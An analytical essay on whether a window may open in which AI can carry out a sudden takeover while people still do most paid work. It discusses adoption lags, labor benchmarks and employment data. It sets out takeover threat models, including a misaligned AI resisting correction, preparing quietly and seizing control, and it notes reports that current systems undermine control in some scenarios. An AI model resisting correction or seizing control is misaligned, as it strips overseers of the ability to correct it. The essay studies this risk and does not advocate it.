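# The gap between AI's ability to replace workers and actual job displacement as a window for sudden takeover

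## Two ways to lose control and the dates that matter

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives roughly this definition, which it applies both to AI systems actively undermining the measures that keep them in check and to people passively giving control away. Writers on the subject usually treat these as separate risks, called sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment.

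Gradual disempowerment comes from AI replacing people in the economy and in institutions, so it can happen no faster than that replacement. In most accounts, however, a sudden takeover requires only an AI capable enough to carry it out. Replacement tends to be slow, since firms, hospitals and ministries can take years to adopt a tool that already works. This raises the question of whether AI could become able to seize control while people still do most of the work, and if so, how long that situation would last.

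### Sudden takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a sudden takeover, misaligned AI seizes decisive control over people in a short, deliberate move. Only the seizure is sudden. The research leading up to it could take decades, and the AI could prepare quietly for some time before acting.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" view of how AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and traces the usual reasoning to two theses by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals call for similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If both are true, a capable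 AI with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected AI would no longer pursue that goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only aim is to maximize paperclip production eliminates people, partly so that nobody can switch it off.

An AI can end up with the wrong goal even if its developers are careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the mathematical objectives developers use in training often capture only part of what they intend, and that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. A wrong goal would not necessarily lead to a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources or freedom of action might help a system, depending on its objective and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Whether capability alone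 would be enough for a takeover is also open to dispute.

Employment hardly figures in this story, which matters for timing. The AI could be running in one company's data center while nearly everyone on Earth goes to the same job as the year before.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a coordinated seizure of power. The best-known statement of the idea is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). In their account, this can happen even if the AI systems follow instructions faithfully throughout.

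The argument begins with the observation that economies and governments now serve human interests tolerably well. As 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges in summarizing the argument, they also produce wars and pollution, but on the whole people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. These systems stay roughly in line with human interests partly because people explicitly steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy.

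The other part is easier to overlook, and most of the argument depends on it. Institutions have so far needed people to function. A company needs workers, who can quit or strike, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and if it treats them badly enough, they stop paying, fighting or turning up. The need for human labor therefore acts as a safeguard that nobody had to design.

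If AI does the work, a firm that employs almost nobody loses little by ignoring what workers want. A state that collects its revenue from automated companies and staffs its army and ministries with machines has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. The explicit controls, consumer choice and voting, weaken too, because consumers need an income and votes count for less when voters have no other leverage.

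Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may make existing faults in institutions worse. No institution's aims match human interests exactly, and AI could pursue those aims more powerfully than human staff did. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make more addictive content. The damage then spreads between domains, because economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. People who turn to government when markets fail them may find that government has drifted in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues see this process ending in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe even without an AI coup.

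80,000 Hours suggests that people would let this happen because of competition. A financial firm might beat its rivals by using AI trading systems, or a politician might win an election with AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, and their success pushes everyone else to follow. The loss of control becomes apparent only later, when a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price collapses, or a government official discovers that nobody in the department understands the systems well enough to change what they do.

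*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over them; incapacitation, where AI undermines their power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. A sudden takeover is a clear case of domination, while gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" alternative to the decisive view is similar to gradual disempowerment, except that many smaller harms from AI wear down a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse.

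There are good reasons to doubt that the process would run as smoothly as the argument suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work and decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to reverse it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and the Kulveit group both describe only feedback that reinforces the risk. In their accounts, societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but Jedlička argues that real societies would see conflict and organized resistance.

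This criticism seems right about the forecast, but it weakens the underlying mechanism less, since that concerns what happens to human leverage if replacement goes ahead. Strikes, licensing rules and public hostility affect the use of AI in workplaces much more directly than they affect research inside AI companies. Such resistance could therefore delay gradual disempowerment for years while a takeover becomes possible at about the same date as before. Only resistance that affected AI development itself would delay both.

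### Why the gradual route needs adoption

At each step of the argument, the trouble comes from AI actually doing the work, and the mere ability to do it changes very little. If a model could replace every accountant in a country but had so far replaced none, firms would still need their accountants, the state would still tax their salaries, and the accountants could still go on strike.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks the gradual route into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labor, and the consequence is that people lose autonomy. The hazard leads to the event only through widespread use, so a capable AI that few people use does not cause the displacement or the loss of autonomy. On this model, much of the risk management has to happen in how society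 integrates AI and provides for the people it displaces. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, similarly separates the tasks that AI could technically automate from those it effectively does automate, because checking, liability and integration all have costs.

Job displacement is only a rough measure of how much influence people have lost. A minister who always follows an AI adviser's recommendations still counts as employed, even though the AI is making much of the real decision. People can also lose cultural influence early, since AI-generated material can become widespread well before AI replaces many workers. Some influence could therefore be lost before job counts show any displacement. But the loss of leverage that most worries Kulveit and colleagues comes from people no longer being needed, so it can't happen while their work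 is still necessary.

### Four dates

Four dates are enough to state the timing question precisely, and arguments about it often go wrong by running two of them together.

Labor capability arrives when AI can do most paid work, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Narrower definitions are common. In *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, which excludes manual jobs such as plumbing and bricklaying.

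Realized displacement arrives when AI does a stated share of the work that people would otherwise do. The date means little unless the share is specified, and half is a convenient choice. Jobs that are never filled count too, so a firm that uses AI instead of hiring ten clerks has displaced ten clerks, even though it fired nobody. The time between labor capability and realized displacement is the adoption lag. Alexander measures a version of it that he calls the diffusion gap, which runs from when AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs to when it does half of them. The length of such a lag is a separate forecasting problem, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as one. Two forecasters can agree on the year human-level AI arrives and still disagree widely about the economy ten years later.

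Takeover capability arrives when AI could carry out a sudden takeover if it tried. This is the hardest of the four to observe, because nobody can run the full test and because it depends on the defenders as well as the AI. A system that would succeed against careless security might fail against good security. According to the Singapore Consensus, the existing evidence concerns specific component capabilities and does not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

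The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer prevent a loss of control. It may come well before anything visible happens. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover* gives the example of a superhuman AI that its developers still keep confined. Nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. Conquest might take years more, but it is already too late to change the outcome. In another example, the AI systems are weak and narrow but make so much money that political opposition rules out slowing down, and safety techniques keep falling behind.

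Alexander defines the point of no return more strictly, as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or AI might run so much of the government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate a change of course. Sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment, or a mixture of the two could therefore lead past this point.

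An AI could become capable of takeover before or after the point of no return. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI, people lose their chance to prevent a takeover before any AI is in a position to carry one out. But developers might still be able to retrain or withdraw an AI months after it becomes capable of takeover, because it has not tried to take over and perhaps has no goal that would lead it to.

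### The window

The window is the period, if there is one, after AI becomes capable of taking over and before it actually displaces workers. During this period, AI could seize control while people still do most of the work.

The window can open even if AI can do most paid work before it can take over. Suppose, using made-up years, that AI can do most paid work by 2030, becomes able to take over in 2033, and does half of people's work only in 2040. Takeover is then possible seven years before displacement. If firms adopted AI faster, so that it did half the work by 2032, there would be no window.

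Which capability arrives first is therefore a separate question from which event can happen first. AI will probably learn bookkeeping long before it learns to overthrow a government. That doesn't settle whether a window opens, because bookkeepers may keep their jobs long after AI can do them.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, another 2020 essay, separates the questions of which capabilities come first, how much sooner they come, and how long each set then takes to have its effect. One scenario in it resembles the example above. Technologies that could speed up economic growth exist several years before any AI powerful enough to cause a point of no return. But the point of no return still comes before the growth, because the technologies take years to spread around the world, while the AI only has to neutralize its opposition. Kokotajlo says plainly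 that the opposite order is also possible. The essay is about growth in world output rather than displaced work, so only the structure of the comparison carries over.

Alexander's forecasts partly support this view. In most of the futures he considers likely, AI surpasses the best human minds in most fields before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. AI at that level would not yet be able to take over. He thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI and wide diffusion, or a far more extreme superintelligence and some unknown amount of diffusion. If a takeover also requires wide diffusion, the window shrinks and may vanish.

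Even a long window shows only that a takeover is feasible, not that any AI will attempt one. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes AI models' capabilities (what they can do) from their propensities (how they tend to behave), and the window concerns only capabilities. An AI could be able to seize power for all seven years of the example and have no inclination to do so. Evidence about propensities has to come from elsewhere, and there is little of it so far. According to the Singapore Consensus, today's systems do use their limited ability to undermine control in certain scenarios, and the International AI Safety Report judges current methods of assessing both capabilities and propensities to be unreliable.

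## Why jobs change years after AI can do the work

The window can be long only if people keep doing their jobs for years after AI becomes able to do them. Something similar happened with one narrow task, connecting telephone calls, which operators first did by hand at a switchboard. A machine that could do this existed by March 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain why the change took nearly a century in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

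AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators, even though it was huge, had plenty of capital, understood automatic switching and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay mainly to how operators fit into the rest of the business. Pricing, billing, accounting and customer relations had all developed around manual switching, so the company had to change them, and adapt the machines too, before automation was worthwhile. Even then, the benefits were mostly in large cities, where the number of possible connections overwhelmed the switchboards. Small rural exchanges had little to gain. Machines took almost forty years to take over the whole service after congressional hearings around 1940 raised the fear that they would do so within a few.

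AT&T was a single company and a regulated monopoly, so its ninety-year timeline doesn't predict how long AI will take. Some technologies have spread quickly. Farmers took up hybrid seed corn without changing much else about how they farmed, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganizing medicine. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference to how many other activities depend on the task being automated.

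### From a working model to a smaller payroll

Several things have to happen between a laboratory result and a change in staffing. A developer turns the model into a product, an organization buys it, managers reorganize work around it, and eventually someone decides the organization needs fewer people. A hospital is a good example because it faces nearly every cause of delay.

An AI model's good test results may not carry over to a hospital ward. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The example comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on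 the essay, explains that Narayanan and Kapoor see a recurring gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably.

Epic's tool was much simpler than current AI models, so its failure is weak evidence that they would fail. A hospital would still want to see a new product work on its own patients, and that takes time however good the model is. This delay ends once the product has a convincing record in real use.

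Developers also have to fit a general model to each customer's task, which can cost more than the task is worth. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarizes a study of 414 tasks that computer vision could take over in some way. In its example, five bakers at a small bakery spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save around $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost. Across the US economy, automation made financial sense for only 23% of the pay that goes to visual tasks. If suppliers sold the same system to a whole industry, that figure could reach 88%.

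Customization therefore stops being an obstacle when suppliers can spread its cost over many buyers, or when it becomes cheap. General-purpose models have probably made it cheaper, since users can often describe a task in ordinary language, whereas an older vision system had to be trained for it. The Brookings figures are based on 2022 wages and may overstate the problem for newer AI.

Next, the hospital has to buy the product. Until it settles who is responsible when the model misses a case, its doctors have good reason to keep checking everything themselves. Companies have the same difficulty. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard. Look at India* (2025) reports that executives want to know whether they can rely on AI without shifting risk onto individuals, and that projects stall when accountability is unclear. Medical products may also need approval from a regulator, and the hospital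 may have years left on a contract with another supplier. The AI also has to cost less to run than the staff time it saves. Some of these delays end on a known date, such as when a contract expires, but questions of liability can last until a court, an insurer or a legislature settles them.

A hospital may gain little from buying AI. If the AI reads scans in seconds but patients wait six weeks for a scanner, the hospital treats no more patients. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report repeatedly finding that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work AI can do, and that the real bottlenecks are elsewhere, often in regulation. Similarly, Feigenbaum and Gross note that shops adopting barcode scanners in the 1970s needed new inventory software, new labels from their suppliers and trained staff before they got the full benefit.

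Much of the delay at this step comes before anyone is willing to try reorganizing. Once someone commits to it, reorganization can go quickly. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, gives the example of Henry Ford rebuilding production at the Highland Park factory around the moving assembly line in 1913–14. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months.

The last step is staffing, which may change little even after a clear technical success. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan points out that projections show radiology growing for decades. Narayanan knows of no ability in which radiologists still beat AI that would explain this growth, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. A radiologist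 also talks to surgeons, takes responsibility for the diagnosis and decides which scan to order.

Managers may be reluctant to dismiss people because of severance costs, union agreements or loyalty. They can instead reduce staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, which would hit new entrants first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports signs of this pattern, with the youngest workers in exposed occupations bearing most of the effect so far. A recession can abruptly end this reluctance. Levy Yeyati cites research by Jaimovich and Siu, who found that routine jobs disappear mainly in recessions and do not come back. Displacement by AI could therefore stay low for years, then rise sharply in a single downturn.

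Displacement also differs from unemployment. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanized over half of the American telephone network and eliminated most operator jobs in the places it converted. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that existing operators were worse off but that later generations of young women took other jobs. Young women's overall employment changed little, even though machines had taken over the task.

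### How long earlier technologies took

Factory electrification is the standard example of slow adoption, largely because of a 1990 article by the economist Paul David. The Faster, Please! piece *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats the article's best-known figures. The light bulb dates from 1879, but around 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article, puts the motors' share of factory power at half by around 1920, roughly forty years after the first central power stations.

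David's measure, the share of factory power that came from electric motors, resembles realized displacement because it tracks how much of the work the new technology does. The delay had the same cause as the one at AT&T. Older factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with a single large electric motor left the rest of the factory unchanged. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* traces the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories reorganized in this way.

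Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, which fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

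Fink and colleagues estimated these lags by fitting a curve to how much each country used a technology over time. In their model, growth in use is fastest just after a technology arrives and then levels off, so they can infer the year of arrival from the bend in the curve. The lag is the time from invention to that year.

By this measure, lags have clearly shortened, although part of the drop may come from the method. A technology invented after 2000 has had only about 25 years to arrive anywhere, so the data cannot yet show a 50-year lag. The bigger problem with applying the measure to AI is that it tracks only arrival, which is the start of the process. A country counts as having adopted the computer long before computers do half of its clerical work. AI developers can release a model in most of the world on the same day, which makes the arrival lag nearly zero but does not speed up the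 later stages.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, with early signs that the gap is closing for technologies invented since 2000. Vietnam, for example, took until 1994 to have as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980.

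About 20% of American adults had a PC within three years of the first mass-market models, while generative AI reached 40% within two years, according to a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. They object that a PC cost far more than a chatbot subscription, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using either. If adoption is measured in hours of use, AI might even have spread more slowly.

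Driverless taxis are a modern example. Development took more than two decades, and in 2025 Waymo, the best-known operator, still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training because it could practice against itself. Waymo had to test each improvement on real streets, and safety concerns limited how far it could expand each round of testing.

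The comparison with self-driving cars explains slow development well but is weaker evidence about the adoption lag. For much of those two decades, the cars could not drive well enough to replace a taxi driver, so the lag had not begun.

### The case that adoption will stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the older pattern. They compare it to electricity and think its effects will be just as profound, but spread over decades. In a summary of their essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights its central claim that a general-purpose technology can spread no faster than people and their institutions change.

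"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from AI research to social change into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision by people and firms to use those products, and diffusion covers the wider changes in organizations, laws and habits. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a better model removes only some of the delay. Individuals learn slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is much less predictable because many people have to agree to it.

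The theory of AI as normal technology predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so rapid progress in AI models is not evidence against it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who were won over by a disappointing model release had misunderstood the theory.

For high-stakes decisions, their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most of these use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, largely because nobody can easily check how a more complex model will behave in every situation. For ordinary work, they point to how little people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and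 related technologies?* puts the share of users at 62% in May 2026, but that figure doesn't measure hours of use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day.

Their theory is partly a recommendation that societies keep people in charge of important decisions and use safety rules to slow adoption where mistakes are costly. Governments could ignore this advice, and competition might push firms to ignore it too. They also concede in a footnote that they could be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI, which then does the same.

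### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. It argues that they studied the most cautious users, but the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A doctor can open a chatbot and ask for a second opinion without the meetings, budget, IT staff and training that a hospital needs when it buys a sepsis tool.

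The AI Futures Project cites one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also describes how the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Fear of errors does not seem to have held back the company or its users.

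Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this account of AI use in medicine. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently asked different questions, and "clinical decisions" can include many different uses.

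The dispute matters less for job displacement than it may seem. A doctor who checks every treatment plan with an AI still has a job. Doctors can use AI informally before the hospital buys it, but the hospital has not reorganized anything or reduced its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about when AI will do half of people's work.

The AI Futures Project expects the important early adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it cares more about what they could do with AI than about how many workers they replace. It accepts that adoption will be slower where industry has to build robots and refit factories. But it disagrees with the lesson Narayanan and Kapoor draw from driverless cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learned as efficiently from experience would not need decades on the road.

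### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Unlike earlier technologies, a capable enough AI could help its buyers install it. It could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, learn local routines from old messages, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. Second Thoughts offers a version of this as a likely objection to the claim that adoption will be slow. Firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, but AI might adapt itself to jobs as they are. AT&T's machines could not do that, so adoption had to wait until people redesigned both the machines and the business around them.

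The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them.

AI could shorten some delays in its own adoption more than others. Integration, training and planning are mostly mental work, and an AI that can do most paid work can presumably do that work too. Other delays come from waiting for an event or for someone's agreement. A clinical trial takes months to show whether patients recover, a contract runs until it expires, and a legislature has to vote. AI could prepare better arguments for the vote, but as long as people hold the authority, they can take their time or refuse. AI that can install itself would therefore speed up the reorganization of work in lightly regulated offices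 much more than the approval of a medical device.

Competition could also speed up adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might outcompete cautious rivals, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Investors can also buy firms whose managers are reluctant to adopt AI. Levy Yeyati describes Project Prometheus, a start-up led by Jeff Bezos and Vikram Bajaj, which in early 2026 announced plans to raise tens of billions of dollars for a holding company that would target industrial firms disrupted by AI. It aims to reorganize whole industries around its own AI systems rather than sell tools to existing manufacturers. The announcement doesn't show that the plan will work, but it supports Levy Yeyati's point that the speed of adoption depends on what firms choose to do and is not fixed by the technology.

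### Fast and slow sectors

These delays vary so much between sectors that an average can be misleading. Firm size alone makes a large difference. In the computer vision study that Brookings describes, a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, and a small bakery none of it. A company that works mainly on computers can try a new AI model in an afternoon, while a factory may have to stop production to install a robot. Delays also tend to be longer where a mistake could kill someone, as with a drug dose, than where it would do little harm, as in an advertising draft.

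The AI industry may adopt AI faster than any other. Cotra, who edits *Planned Obsolescence*, a newsletter on the future of AI, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. The estimate covers chip designers and chip factories as well as the companies that train models. Cotra argues that the industry faces little consumer regulation, likes new technology and is already automating its own research as fast as it can. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the business. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the work by then, making the newest ones easier to add.

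Cotra calls the question an open research problem. The estimate is more convincing for software than for hardware, because AI researchers already work on computers and know the models better than anyone. Chip manufacturing involves long sequences of interdependent physical steps, the same situation that slowed AT&T. AT&T also made its own equipment, so bringing suppliers in-house does not guarantee a fast transition. But AT&T had no serious competitor, and AI companies have several.

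Government agencies can be very slow to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernize have become obvious. Feigenbaum and Gross report that the US tax agency had to change procedures across the whole organization when it replaced manual processing of returns with automatic data processing. Individual officials can adopt new tools much faster than their agencies. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

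AI companies employ very few people compared with hospitals, schools and government offices. If they automated their own research within two years of being able to, total employment would hardly change, but AI could start to improve much faster. Long lags in the rest of the economy would keep most people at work. A short lag in the AI industry and a long one elsewhere would together make the window longer than either would alone.

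## How far displacement lags capability in 2026

AI scores much better on tests of paid work than its small effect on employment would suggest. The size of this gap is hard to measure because researchers have fairly good tests of what AI can do, patchier data on how much people use it, and only indirect evidence of how many jobs it has replaced. Some of the gap may not be an adoption lag, since that lag starts only once AI can do most paid work, and a good test score may not mean that it can.

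### Tests built from paid work

The most direct way to test whether AI can do a job is to give it real work from that job. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this with tasks drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They work in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. In October 2025 the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and performance was improving roughly linearly. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered whether AI with human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts.

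AI agents did far worse in another test from the same month. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed only 2.5% of them acceptably. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the test with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its own summary, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, that the test contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project.

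The agent must complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's version. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, takes the majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement between them. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

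That rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the jump to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this score covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before evaluators could score the rest. If the model had failed every missing project, it would still have scored 14.6%.

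Part of the increase comes from how the Center for AI Safety ran the newer models. It gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the money ran out. A business could set up its agents the same way, so the higher scores reflect what AI can now do, but they are a less reliable guide to how fast the underlying models are improving.

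Many of the failures are near misses. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but its prongs were crudely rounded and a client would not have accepted it as finished. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

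The automation rate can understate how much labor AI might save because it counts only complete success. An agent that does nine tenths of a project and leaves the rest to a professional scores zero, yet a design studio with ten such agents might need fewer designers. Someone still has to find the faulty tenth, though, and AI is not yet good at that. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order but accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. To catch GPT-5.5's fake picture, it would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which takes the same computer skills that the agents lack.

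Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. This makes it hard to infer from a score how many jobs AI could replace. Most jobs mix many kinds of tasks, and an employer who needs a person for a few of them may have to keep that person even if AI can do the rest.

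The choice of projects probably explains much of the difference between the two tests' results. The Remote Labor Index includes many 3D modeling, video and audio projects, which require skill with specialized software. The 15.8% score may therefore understate what AI can do in an office that mostly produces reports and spreadsheets, where GDPval could be the better guide.

Both tests probably make AI look better at whole jobs than it is. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review them alongside a similar test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end. For each task, someone has already worked out what the client wants, collected the files and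 written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

All three tests cover digital work, so they don't show whether AI could replace a plumber or a nurse. Little evidence in 2026 supports the claim that AI can already do most paid work of every kind. The more serious question is whether it can do most knowledge work, which is the threshold in Scott Alexander's diffusion gap.

### How much people use it

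By May 2026, 62% of American adults used generative AI, but that figure doesn't distinguish between people who use it all day and those who use it once a week. An estimate from August 2024 found that generative AI assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours, which is probably too low by now.

Government surveys could eventually give a better picture. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the federal data relevant to AI in American workplaces. But surveys that ask businesses whether they use AI have the same weakness as surveys of individuals. A law firm where one partner occasionally summarizes documents with a chatbot and one that has stopped hiring junior staff would both answer yes.

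Records from AI companies are more detailed. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by the job tasks they resemble. Such records can show, for example, that people use AI more for contracts than for court appearances. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and they can't show what happened to the worker. A lawyer who drafts a contract with Claude may spend the saved hour on another client, go home early or eventually lose the job, and the conversation would look the same in each case.

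Programming at AI companies shows how high use can go when little stands in the way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80% as of May 2026. Programmers there still have plenty to do, partly because, as Anthropic describes it, their work involves more than writing code. A new employee might get a precise instruction, such as fixing a broken export button, while someone with more experience might get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI could write all of the company's code while people continued to make those decisions.

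### Jobs lost and people never hired

Jobs that employers never fill because of AI are harder to count than layoffs. Laid-off workers show up in unemployment statistics and sometimes in the news, but there is no record of who would have got a job without AI, so researchers have to estimate the number.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of how far American white-collar employment is below its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers extended the growth from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. If that growth had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million.

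White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs would have been added if the old trend had continued. The researchers conclude that the missing workers are mostly people who were never hired.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. The choice of baseline matters too, since white-collar employment might have grown more slowly after 2019 even without AI, rate increases or a pandemic. The decline began in the spring of 2023, and more than two years later the best agent could still complete only one in forty of the Remote Labor Index's projects. AI might have reduced hiring in those years by making existing staff more productive, but it could hardly have replaced many people outright.

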